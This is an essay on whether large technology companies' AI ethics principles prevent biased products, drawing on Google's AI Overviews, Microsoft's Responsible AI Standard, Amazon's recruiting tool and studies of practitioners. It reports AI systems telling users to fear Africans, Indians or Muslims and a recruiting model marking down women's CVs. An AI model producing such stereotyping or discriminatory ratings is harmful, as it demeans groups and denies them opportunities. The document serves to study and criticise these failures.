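# AI ethics principles and biased products at large technology companies

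## What the companies promised and how bias in a product is measured

AI ethics principles are a company's published statement of the values its AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Google published seven in June 2018, the second of which was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". In August 2026, people who typed "I'm alone with an African" into Google's search box could get advice to lock the door, move to a safe space and call emergency services. Tangermann and Christian (2026) ran the search for the news site Futurism after a Reddit user pointed out the pattern. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, they reported receiving similar advice about "an Indian" and about people from numerous other countries. Google's text included the caveat that being with another person is a concern only if the user feels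 threatened, but then again suggested that the user leave the area.

The advice appeared in an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google shows above its search results. These summaries reach more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (2026), the information retrieval researcher Mitra reproduced the alarm for "muslim" but got nothing comparable for "christian" or "hindu". Other users did report harmful answers for other religions and identities. Mitra explains that results almost certainly differ by place, time and user, and that Google may be drawing at random from several possible answers. The screenshots therefore show that Google gave such answers, but not how often it did so or which groups fared worst. A week later, Euronews reported a similar complaint from users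 of Gemini, Google's AI model, in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

A product is biased when it systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently in a way that observers judge unfair. The large technology companies have had written promises about bias for years, along with staff, rules and tools for keeping them, which the industry calls responsible AI. A company's operational practice is how it builds, tests, releases and repairs a product, and the promises matter only as far as they affect this practice.

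### The wording of the promises

In the post announcing its AI principles, *AI at Google: our principles*, Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Android Police (2018), a technology news site, described the principles as guidelines for both engineering and business decisions, but qualified the description with "allegedly".

Other companies wrote their own AI principles. IBM, under its then chief executive Ginni Rometty, offered its *Principles for Trust and Transparency* to the rest of the industry as a roadmap. It formed an AI Ethics Board in 2019 (IBM, 2024). Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six principles, including fairness. Microsoft (2022) later published the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard*, an internal rulebook that turns the six into requirements for product teams. Facebook (2021), which became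 Meta later that year, set out five "pillars" and said they were strongly influenced by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and by an expert group of the European Commission.

In 2021, *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics* (Chi, Lurie and Mulligan) described an "explosion" of such statements from companies, governments and international bodies. Chi, Lurie and Mulligan wanted to include Amazon in their study of corporate documents but left it out because they found too little from the company on AI ethics. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has since published *Responsible AI*, a page that lists eight "dimensions". Two of the older texts have also changed. IBM now works from a broader framework, its *Approach to Responsible Technology*. Google replaced its seven principles with three in February 2025, and bias now takes up part of one line in its *AI Principles*.

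| Company | Promise about bias | Test attached to it | Owner attached to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2018 | "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" | None | None |
| Google, since 2025 | "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to "avoid unfair bias" | Testing, with no metric | None |
| Microsoft | "AI systems should treat all people fairly" | None in the principle; targets per group in the Standard | None in the principle; reviewers and an Office of Responsible AI in the Standard |
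| IBM, earlier text | Bias "can never be fully eliminated" | "continually test our systems", with no threshold | None |
| IBM, current text | AI systems should "operate fairly within their intended context" | None in the promise; a software toolkit elsewhere on the page | Responsible Technology Board |
| Facebook, 2021 | Products "should treat everyone fairly and work equally well for all people" | Fairness Flow, an in-house measuring tool | Responsible AI team |
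| AWS | "Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders" | None | None |

None of the five companies put a number in its promise, and they promised different kinds of things. Facebook promised an outcome, equal performance for everyone, which an outsider could in principle check. Its tool, Fairness Flow, was more modest than that promise. It helped engineers detect certain forms of statistical bias in certain types of model, and Facebook hoped "eventually" to measure all its AI products in a similar way. In its earlier wording, IBM acknowledged the limits of the task and promised effort, but it set no level of bias that would count as failure. Amazon promises to consider impacts, which a team can do and still ship the product unchanged.

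Google's 2018 AI principles, unlike the current ones, listed the characteristics that most concerned the company. These included race, ethnicity, nationality and religious belief, the same attributes that appear in the searches of August 2026.

Amazon sells its bias tests to customers through AWS. The product, SageMaker Clarify, looks for imbalances in data and for gaps in a model's performance between groups, and AWS tells customers that "your task is making deliberate design choices for your specific use case". Chi and colleagues had found the same division of labour in 46 documents from Google, Microsoft and the business-software company Salesforce. The companies claimed expertise in ethics but left their customers to decide whom diversity and inclusion should protect. This makes some sense when a bank or a hospital builds on another company's model, since the supplier may not know how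 it will be used. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI Overviews, which Google itself generates and shows to the public.

### Representational and allocative harm

The alarm about Africans and Muslims is a representational harm, meaning one that demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. It can occur without anyone losing a job or a loan. The alarm does harm by telling a very large audience that ordinary people are dangerous because of where they come from or what they believe.

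Allocative harm withholds a good from a group, such as a job, a loan or the chance to see an advertisement. Meta's advertising system shows how it can arise without anyone intending it. Meta's *Responsible AI* explains that the company's policies forbid advertisers to discriminate, but that advertisements for jobs, credit and housing may still reach demographic groups unevenly when the advertiser chooses neutral targeting. Who sees an advertisement also depends on people's interests and activity on the platform, and on competition in the auctions for each advertising slot. For instance, if other advertisers bid more for women's attention, a job advertisement that isn't targeted by sex can reach more men than women. Meta wrote that it had developed a machine-learning method to distribute such advertisements more equitably.

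Public outcry is a poor guide to how much allocative harm a product does. A user who gets an offensive summary can see it and share a screenshot, but a woman who was never shown a job advertisement has no reason to suspect anything. Only someone who can compare ad delivery across many people will find the pattern.

Microsoft also sets goals for a simpler problem, a product that works worse for some people than for others. This gap in "quality of service" can lead to people being insulted or denied a loan, but it does not always do so. It is the easiest of these problems to measure.

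### How an average hides a failure

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a system's errors separately for each group instead of reporting one average. Suppose a company tests a face-recognition system on 1,000 photographs, 900 of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. The system misreads 9 of the lighter-skinned faces (1%) and 30 of the darker-skinned faces (30%). A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 3.9% would miss the difference between the two groups.

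The average is a weighted sum:

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 3.9%

The overall error rate therefore depends on who is in the test set as well as how good the system is. The same system would have an error rate of about 1.6% on a test set of 980 lighter-skinned faces and 20 darker-skinned ones, and 15.5% on a set with 500 of each. A team can also lower the overall rate without reducing errors on darker-skinned faces. Halving the error rate on lighter-skinned faces, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers the overall rate to 3.45% but widens the gap between the groups.

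The most common difficulty with splitting the results is small numbers. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 errors in 100 faces are consistent with a true error rate between about 21% and 39%, while 6 errors in 20 faces are consistent with a rate between about 10% and 50%. A company that collected few darker-skinned faces can therefore detect a problem without being able to tell how large it is or whether a repair worked.

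The result of a bias test also depends on which groups it compares. A system could make no errors on lighter-skinned men or darker-skinned women but misread 10% of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. If the four groups were the same size, the error rate would be 5% for men and for women, and 5% for lighter and for darker skin, so the system would pass both a test by sex and a test by skin colour. Microsoft's Standard therefore has teams look at groups "defined by a combination of factors".

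A company must also decide whether to measure a gap as a difference or a ratio, because the choice can change which system counts as less fair. If one system has error rates of 1% and 2% for two groups, the rates differ by one percentage point, and the higher is double the lower. If another has rates of 20% and 25%, they differ by five points, but the higher is only a quarter above the lower. Microsoft lets its teams use either measure.

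An academic study in March 2020 found that speech-to-text products across the industry had error rates for some Black speakers nearly double those for white users, according to *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft had launched the first version of its Standard internally the previous autumn. After the study, it reviewed its own work and concluded that its testing before release "had not accounted satisfactorily" for how differently people speak. It then brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings. The study was an external audit, a test by people who do not work for the company that makes the product, and it found a gap that Microsoft's own tests had missed. Microsoft's admission is good evidence of this because it was against the company's interest. It is weaker evidence that the changes worked, since Microsoft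 gave no error rates from before or after.

A tester can measure stereotyping by holding a sentence constant, changing only the group, as Mitra did with "muslim", "christian" and "hindu", and counting how often each version draws a demeaning answer. This works even though stereotypes have no right answer against which to count errors. When answers vary from one attempt to the next, the test needs many attempts. If a query produced an alarming summary once in every 50 attempts, a tester who tried it ten times would miss the fault about four times in five, and would need some 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An error that rare would still occur regularly in a product with two billion users.

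### Where a promise can get lost

IBM's *Artificial Intelligence Pillars* traces bias to the algorithm and the data, to cultural and institutional expectations, and to use in settings that the designers did not consider. Choosing how to measure bias is one of at least six decisions that can each undo a company's promise of fairness. The others concern the system's goal, data, launch, monitoring and repair. Microsoft's Standard of June 2022 contains a written requirement for each of the six.

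A team first has to document how the system solves the problem it is meant for, and whether its inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for. Some goals fail at this point, and balancing the data cannot fix them. For example, in 2022 Microsoft stopped offering open access to software that was supposed to read emotions from faces, partly because scientists do not agree on what an emotion is.

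The team must check that every data set includes the groups it has identified as at risk, and collect more data where there are gaps. It must write down a maximum difference in performance between groups and any minimum performance level that all of them should reach. Systems that allocate jobs, credit, housing and similar goods need a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive them.

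The Standard is least strict about launch decisions. A team that misses its fairness targets has to reconsider the design, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, such as background noise for speech recognition, and tell customers about it. No fairness requirement blocks a release over a missed target, though reviewers have to look at the impact assessment again before a product moves to a new release stage, and they may well object.

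Microsoft's rules on stereotyping are looser still. The team must write an evaluation plan, carry it out and try to reduce the risk, but it has no numerical target to meet. Microsoft's reason is that methods for reducing such harms are less advanced than methods for closing gaps in service or allocation, which seems a fair description of the science in 2022. A summary like Google's would have fallen under the least demanding part of one of the industry's more detailed rulebooks.

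After release, teams must keep running the evaluations, give the public a way to submit feedback, and agree on a plan with their reviewers when a system no longer meets a target. They must also record in advance how long it would take to withdraw the system, switch off a feature or update a model. Mitigation is any step that reduces bias, from changing the training data to filtering the output. One form, suppression, blocks a label, query or answer without changing the underlying model. Suppression is fast, but on its own it may address little beyond the complaint the company received.

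Microsoft's Standard sets these requirements but contains no record of how often teams met their targets or what happened when they missed them.

### Google's progress report of February 2026

Google's principles and progress reports include no rulebook of comparable detail, and the fullest recent account of its practice is Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Richardson and King (2026), the two vice presidents who announced the report, wrote in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that responsible development was now "fully embedded" in the company's product work. They described the principles as "north star standards", whereas Google had described them as "concrete" in 2018.

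Google says it runs large-scale evaluations of its models and products and also uses red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find faults that standard tests might miss. Its content team completed more than 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025, across text, audio, images and video. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, examined the company's most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and the manipulation of users.

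Before a launch, Google assesses whether the product needs more safeguards, and experts guided by the AI Principles review the launch. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central risk reviews and their own forums. After launch, automated systems and human reviewers watch for problems, and Google monitors complaints on social media, where the searches of August 2026 surfaced.

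Google names child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key risk areas for its content policies, but not bias. The report's sixteen-page text does not mention bias or fairness. The closest it comes is a "commitment to equity" in a passage about eye screening for Aboriginal communities in Australia. Google's earlier *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) and its later update (Google, 2022) both reprinted the promise to avoid unfair bias.

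Google may still have been testing for bias. The four risk areas follow the word "including", so the list is open, and the principles that guide the reviewers still contain the promise. But a reader cannot learn from the report whether anyone tested AI Overviews for stereotypes, what threshold applied, or who would have had to approve the result. Red teaming as the report describes it could miss stereotypes, because Google's teams simulate malicious actors who try to misuse a system, and a person who types "I'm alone with an Indian" may have no such intent.

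### Four explanations

People disagree about why such promises did not reliably carry over into the products. The most suspicious view is that the principles are what critics call ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. A more charitable view is that companies mean what they write, but their engineers lack methods for turning a word like "fairness" into something they can build and check. Others blame the organisation, in which ethics staff may find a fault but have no power to delay or change the product. There may also be no agreed standard of fairness to meet. Facebook (2021), in *What AI fairness in practice looks like at Facebook*, acknowledged dozens of definitions, many of them mathematically incompatible.

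## The view that the principles protect reputations and hold off regulation

Critics can accuse the companies of ethics washing without showing that anyone lied. Publishing principles reassures customers, employees and legislators whether or not the company acts on them, and acting on them costs money. A company can therefore get much of the benefit just by publishing them, as long as the wording is too vague to break and nobody punishes a breach. Critics add that principles tend to appear after scandals, and that companies drop promises that become expensive.

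Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics the new "industry self-regulation" and partly blamed governments, which find it easier to endorse ethics than to write laws. Wagner described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. DeepMind was involved at the time in a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for the sharing.

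Wagner granted that many people who work on technology ethics are rigorous, and proposed six minimum conditions for telling serious efforts from empty ones. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and an independent body should oversee the work. The company should explain how it makes decisions and why it chose its values over others. It should not let ethics replace people's legal rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

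### Vague wording and missing penalties

In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its projects against its AI principles. Munn (2022) pointed out in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that the council would have had no power to veto or halt a project. Google disbanded the council after a scandal over one of the proposed members.

Munn calls AI ethics principles "meaningless" because a company can define a word like "fairness" to suit a product it has already planned, "isolated" because the industry and computer science education largely ignore ethics, and "toothless" because breaking them carries no penalty. Munn cites an experiment in which researchers explicitly told software developers and students to consider their profession's code of ethics. The participants' decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. In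 interviews at five companies that developed AI, every participant called ethics important but said that their development practices did not take it into account.

The experiment is good evidence that reading a code does little by itself. It is weaker evidence about companies that turn their codes into required tests and reviews, as Microsoft does with its Standard. Such requirements are also the best reply to the criticism that principles are vague. People may disagree about what fairness means, but a guideline can still require a company to choose a measure, record the choice and tell users about it. A guideline also does not need to include its own penalties. In the European Union, manufacturers of many products use the CE mark to declare for themselves that they meet safety standards, and they are legally responsible for that declaration. Lawmakers could treat a company's AI principles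 similarly.

Munn would probably accept much of this, since his own proposals include audits backed by lawsuits, fines and bans. The main disagreement is over whether voluntary principles make such enforcement more likely or replace it.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but warns critics against dismissing ethics altogether. Bietti treats moral philosophy as a way of questioning any practice, including corporate self-regulation. The critics need moral philosophy too, because anyone who objects to Google's advice about being alone with an African is making a moral judgement about how a company should portray people.

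### Ethics jobs and research money after scandals

The best evidence about motives comes from inside the companies. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of whom had ethics in their job description. Nearly all gave outside pressure as a primary reason their roles existed. *Owning Ethics* traces that pressure to crises including racial gaps in facial recognition error rates and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". An engineer admitted that the appearance of effort sometimes mattered more than results. At industry events, the researchers routinely heard people present ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules.

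These statements are credible because the speakers had little reason to belittle their own work. However, Metcalf and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that the staff wanted to do good, and they distinguished the job from public relations. Outsiders also can't tell from the timing whether a company embarrassed by a biased product hired ethics staff to protect its reputation or because it had learned something.

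A company that funds ethics research may also influence what researchers regard as an ethical problem. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the technology industry with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguarded public health. They then funded research by independent scientists, but steered the money away from the health effects of smoking.

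Abdalla and Abdalla looked at the computer science faculties of four leading North American universities. Among professors who had published on AI ethics or fairness and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Another 16 gave too little information to classify. Including past jobs and student funding raised the figure to 32 of 33.

In the same paper, direct funding was as common among all professors working on AI (48 of 83, or 58%) as among those working on ethics. The study therefore shows that the whole field relies on industry money, but gives no sign that companies single out ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that companies set out to influence academia. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco industry's intentions, but no comparable case has made the technology companies' internal files public.

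Abdalla and Abdalla's evidence about conferences concerns ethics more directly. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception featured four heads of AI at big banks. Abdalla and Abdalla fear that such influence favours work that treats fairness as a mathematical problem, and sidelines other questions.

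### Whether the principles delayed regulation

De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, examined the charge of ethics washing by searching for what 24 companies had done since committing themselves to AI principles. Fourteen had reported no concrete steps in how they governed AI, and half had produced neither training materials nor software tools. Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest. They had trained employees on a large scale and released free software for measuring and reducing bias. De Laat concluded that the charge of "mere" ethics washing seemed misplaced for these three.

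That verdict is fair only in the narrow sense that the three companies plainly put money and effort into their principles. De Laat relied on what the companies published about themselves, and acknowledged being unable to tell whether any product had become more responsible or whether ethics staff had stopped any project. The free software is not evidence of either, because a company can give away a bias test without requiring its own products to pass it. The company can also profit if outside developers improve the software or become customers.

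The survey's findings on regulation are some evidence against the critics' view. Ten of the 24 companies had taken a public position on government regulation of AI, and nine of them accepted or called for it, at least for some uses. The exception, the German software company SAP, argued in 2018 against new laws for AI and promoted a global code of conduct as "a market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation". This is the closest the survey comes to an open statement that a company wanted to hold off regulation. Google held throughout 2019 that existing law was adequate in most cases, but in January 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI needed to be regulated.

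De Laat infers that any hope of delaying regulation came to nothing, but this is uncertain because nobody knows how quickly legislators would have acted if the companies had published no principles. Companies can also shape a law by supporting it. In December 2018 Microsoft listed what a law on facial recognition should require. A state senator who was also a Microsoft employee wrote the law that Washington State passed in March 2020, which contained much of what was on the list.

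Critics can therefore explain a company's support for regulation as easily as its opposition. This makes their theory harder to refute, which is a reason to test it against what companies do when keeping a promise becomes expensive.

### Google's list of forbidden applications

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse footage from surveillance drones. Many protested, and Google decided to end its involvement. It published its AI principles that June. *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025) describes this as an "apparent response" to the protests.

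Besides the seven principles, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google had now given up a contract and closed off part of a market, so companies don't always put money first. But it acted under pressure from engineers it needed, and losing them might have hurt it more than losing the Pentagon's business.

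Google removed the list in February 2025. The new text promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported. An outsider could check Google's contracts to see whether it had kept a promise not to build weapons, but would find it much harder to show that its oversight was not "appropriate".

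James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave Google's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology used by billions of people, and that companies could now look to common standards from bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to protect people, promote growth and support national security. They said Google would continue to weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

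The post did not mention that the list was gone, and journalists found the change themselves. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the post appeared shortly before Google's financial results. That timing proves little, since companies report results every quarter.

Critics think Google kept its promise until it wanted the business, while Google says the world had changed and helping democratic governments was now the responsible course. Either view would explain the revision, and Google could have sincerely believed its own explanation while knowing that the revision would be profitable.

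Google's removal of the list suggests that it was more than decoration, since Google would have had little reason to remove a list that had never constrained anyone. Even if the only constraint was the embarrassment of openly breaking a promise, the list had some force for more than six years. But Google could drop the list whenever it chose, and no outsider could stop it.

Google left its promise to avoid unfair bias in the principles but shortened it. This fits the critics' argument, because a promise that ruled out no product or customer was much easier to keep in the text. Still, the episode concerned weapons and surveillance, so it isn't evidence of what Google does when it finds that a product is biased.

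### What the view predicts about biased products

If the principles mainly protect reputations, companies can be expected to repair biased products after publicity and only as far as publicity requires. Metcalf and colleagues made a version of this claim, writing that companies don't address biases found by their own researchers "until those products are publicly challenged". The only source they cited was an outside audit of commercial face-analysis software, and an outside audit can't show that a company already knew about the faults it reveals.

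A sincere company would also act after bad publicity if that was how it first learned of the problem, so it matters what the company already knew. Microsoft's work on speech recognition after the March 2020 study could reflect either sincere concern or an effort to protect its reputation. The critics' case would be much stronger if a company's own staff had documented a fault and managers had done nothing until a newspaper reported it.

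A second test is how deep a repair goes. A company that cares only about its reputation can be expected to remove the example in the headlines and leave similar ones, as Google arguably did when it blocked the label "gorilla" in its photo app after the app had applied it to Black people. If Google took the same approach to AI Overviews, it would suppress the summary for "I'm alone with an African" but might leave the same alarm in answers to differently worded questions or questions about nationalities that no journalist had tried. Testers could check by running many variants before and after the repair. A shallow repair might also mean that the engineers had no better method, so it supports the charge of ethics washing only where a deeper repair was available at a reasonable cost.

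The view also implies that companies will be slower to fix harms that users can't see, such as bias in who is shown job advertisements, even when those harms do more damage than an offensive summary.

Evidence against the view would include cases in which a company repaired a fault before outsiders noticed it, kept working on one after the press lost interest, or held back a profitable product because of bias. Such cases may be more common than they appear. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so the public record contains far more failures than faults caught in time.

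## The view that principles fail for want of engineering methods

A company can sincerely promise to avoid unfair bias and still release a biased product, because the promise doesn't specify what engineers should build or measure.

The best-known version of the argument compares AI with medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI, many of which closely resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance was falsely reassuring, because medical principles depend on supports that AI development lacks.

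### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and professional codes oblige doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. For example, an employer who buys recruiting software may want a quick shortlist, while applicants want fair consideration and the company that develops the software owes its main duty to its shareholders. Mittelstadt argues that ethical decisions then become a competition between interests.

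Medicine also has a long history of learning what its principles require, often from atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American research rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and now gives detailed guidance on many practices, whereas the codes of the two largest computing associations were short and theoretical in 2019. Software developers also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes, because they may never find out how their decisions affected people.

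In medicine, ethics committees, hospital policies and earlier cases have already turned principles into narrower rules, so doctors rarely reason straight from a principle to a treatment. AI developers have to turn a principle such as fairness into a norm for their kind of product, and then into a technical requirement, without proven methods for either step. Both steps involve further ethical choices that agreement on the principle doesn't justify, so two teams could sincerely accept the same principle and build products that treat people differently. Researchers had developed methods for bringing values into design, but had tried them mainly in universities. These methods helped teams raise ethical issues, but were poor at showing how far the finished product respected a given value.

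Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued or lose the right to practise. Programmers in most countries need no licence, and a computing association can do little more than expel them. In the experiment that Munn cited, a code of ethics made no discernible difference to software developers' decisions. That result fits a meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt, which found that codes affected behaviour only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

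Only the lack of methods is an engineering problem. Better tools would not align companies' interests with the public's or create penalties for negligence, and Mittelstadt found it hard to dismiss the suspicion that industry uses ethics to delay regulation. The comparison with medicine therefore only partly supports the view that companies are sincere about their principles but lack the methods to apply them. Among other measures, Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and he warns against treating old political disagreements as design flaws.

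### Turning "avoid unfair bias" into a test

Google's 2018 promise to avoid "unfair bias" leaves engineers with six questions: which groups to compare, what harm to look for, how to measure it, how large a gap is too large, who is responsible, and what happens if the product fails. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard addresses all six, some more firmly than others. The right-hand column shows how a team building an imaginary dictation service might answer them.

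| Step | What the Standard requires | Possible answer for a dictation service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named groups | A prioritised list of groups at risk, including combinations of characteristics | Speakers of four dialects, divided by sex and age |
| Named harm | Separate rules for worse service, unequal allocation and stereotyping | Worse service: more mistakes in some people's text |
| Metric | A documented measure and a description of the test data | Word error rate |
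| Threshold | For service and allocation, a maximum gap between groups | No gap above 5 percentage points and no group above 15% |
| Owner | A record of who oversees and controls the system | The product manager, with a named reviewer |
| Decision after failure | For service and allocation, a redesign, then disclosure of any remaining gap | More recordings and a new test, with no launch until the service passes |

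Word error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Suppose two groups who speak different dialects each dictate 10,000 words, and the service makes 900 mistakes for the first group and 1,700 for the second. The error rates are 9% and 17%, so the service exceeds both the limit on the gap between groups and the limit on any one group's error rate. After the team adds recordings of the second dialect, the mistakes fall to 850 and 1,300, or 8.5% and 13%, and the service passes.

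The Standard lets the team choose these numbers, so the team could also have passed without improving anything, by allowing a gap of ten points and setting no limit for each group. Choosing the metric involves judgement too, because word error rate counts a missing "um" and a missing "not" equally, although the second could reverse the meaning of a doctor's note. These are the further ethical choices that Mittelstadt had in mind, and writing them down at least lets a reviewer object.

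Teams have to make some of these choices early, in an Impact Assessment. They typically complete it while defining the product's purpose, and their reviewers must approve it before development starts. In Microsoft's template, teams list which groups need consideration under each fairness goal and explain why. A team that thinks a goal doesn't apply writes "N/A". If neither the team nor its reviewers can think of a harm, the procedure may end there.

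The fairness rules don't block a launch after a failed test, so the dictation team would have to add that ban itself. Another part of the Standard does list discontinuing a system as a possible response when evidence shows that it doesn't do its job. When teams try to reduce the gaps, "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs", according to the fairness rules, which refer them to a lawyer for advice.

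Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes separate requirements for models, platforms and applications, with extra rules for situations such as emotionally sensitive conversations. The company also maintains instructions for engineers on applying the policy. It reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. That is evidence of a working procedure, but the count doesn't show how many products failed or what Microsoft did about them.

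### Model cards and internal audits

Developers also need to record their tests so that other people can check them. A model card describes a model's intended uses, how its developers built it and how it performs for different groups. A datasheet gives similar information about a data set. A customer who learns from a model card that a speech model makes twice as many errors for one dialect as for another can buy a different product. However, developers can report such a gap without deciding whether it is acceptable.

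An internal audit can force that decision. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that a dedicated team of employees check a product against the company's AI principles before launch. They illustrated the audit's five stages with an invented company that wants a photo booth to take a picture when the customer smiles.

The auditors begin by asking what the product is for and whom it could harm. They then interview the people building it, record who is responsible for what and list ways it could fail. For instance, the booth might not work for autistic customers or for people from cultures where it is customary to look serious in formal photographs. Next, the auditors collect the model card, datasheet and other records, and discover that about 78% of the people in the training data are 45 or younger. They test the system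 with inputs chosen to provoke the failures they predicted, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, the auditors and engineers agree on repairs, such as training on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

Raji and colleagues also imagined an audit of software that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the audit might end with the company cancelling the project.

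The audit goes beyond the Standard's written requirements by assigning people to question the product team's choice of groups and measures. Internal auditors can also examine training data and unfinished models, which companies usually keep from outsiders. But they work for the company that wants to sell the product, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become reputation management. They also don't say how close two groups' error rates must be. Aerospace engineers have a standard maximum for critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour of use, but fairness auditors have no comparable figure. Because both products were invented, the proposal shows how an audit could work but not whether one would change a real launch.

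### Amazon's recruiting tool and the limits of deleting words

Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had built and then abandoned software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on CVs from the previous ten years, mostly from men. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made it neutral to those terms, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

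A model can reconstruct much of the information its developers delete. Suppose each of five ordinary words appears on 40% of men's CVs and 20% of women's, independently of the others. Each word then doubles the odds that the applicant is a man. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the odds that a CV with all five words belongs to a man are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If past hiring favoured men, the model can learn to reward these words without inferring anyone's sex, and deleting "women's" does not remove them.

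A better check is to compare the scores of equally qualified men and women. Testers need to know each applicant's sex to do this, even if the model isn't given that information. A company that deletes it everywhere makes the bias harder to find without removing its causes.

Amazon's engineers noticed the bias in its recruiting software in 2015, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017, well before Reuters reported on it. This counts against the idea that companies act on bias only after bad publicity, but Amazon had other reasons to give up, because the software also recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random. Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at the software's recommendations, while Amazon said recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

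### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The fullest evidence on whether engineers have usable methods comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed papers that drew on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar work with people in industry. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Their search covered 2018 to August 2025, though the earliest paper they found dates from 2019. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole team helped group the findings into themes.

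Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they had some stake in the reputations of both the industry and the field. This makes their criticisms of industry more persuasive, but it is also a reason to be more cautious about their account of progress.

Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing became more routine after about 2023. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative, and some had discovered biases "by happenstance". In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where anti-discrimination or privacy law already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing without providing the expertise to do it.

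Many practitioners in the later studies described established procedures. Some teams had dedicated systems for fairness testing, and one study found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers. Teams were more likely than those in earlier studies to look for bias while defining the problem, before they had a model to test. They also made more use of free fairness software, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which few earlier participants had known well.

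Most of this evidence consists of what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews and only two reported controlled experiments. The studies also questioned different people in different years, so a change in who agreed to take part could look like a change in practice. One of the better comparisons interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But people can learn to talk about fairness faster than they learn to build fair products, and the review doesn't measure whether the products became less biased.

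More than 120 of the papers found that practitioners, including some whose job was responsible AI, lacked knowledge or training. Several studies between 2021 and 2025 found that people who wanted to use fairness software didn't understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact, which compares how often groups are selected, and equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified members of each group are selected.

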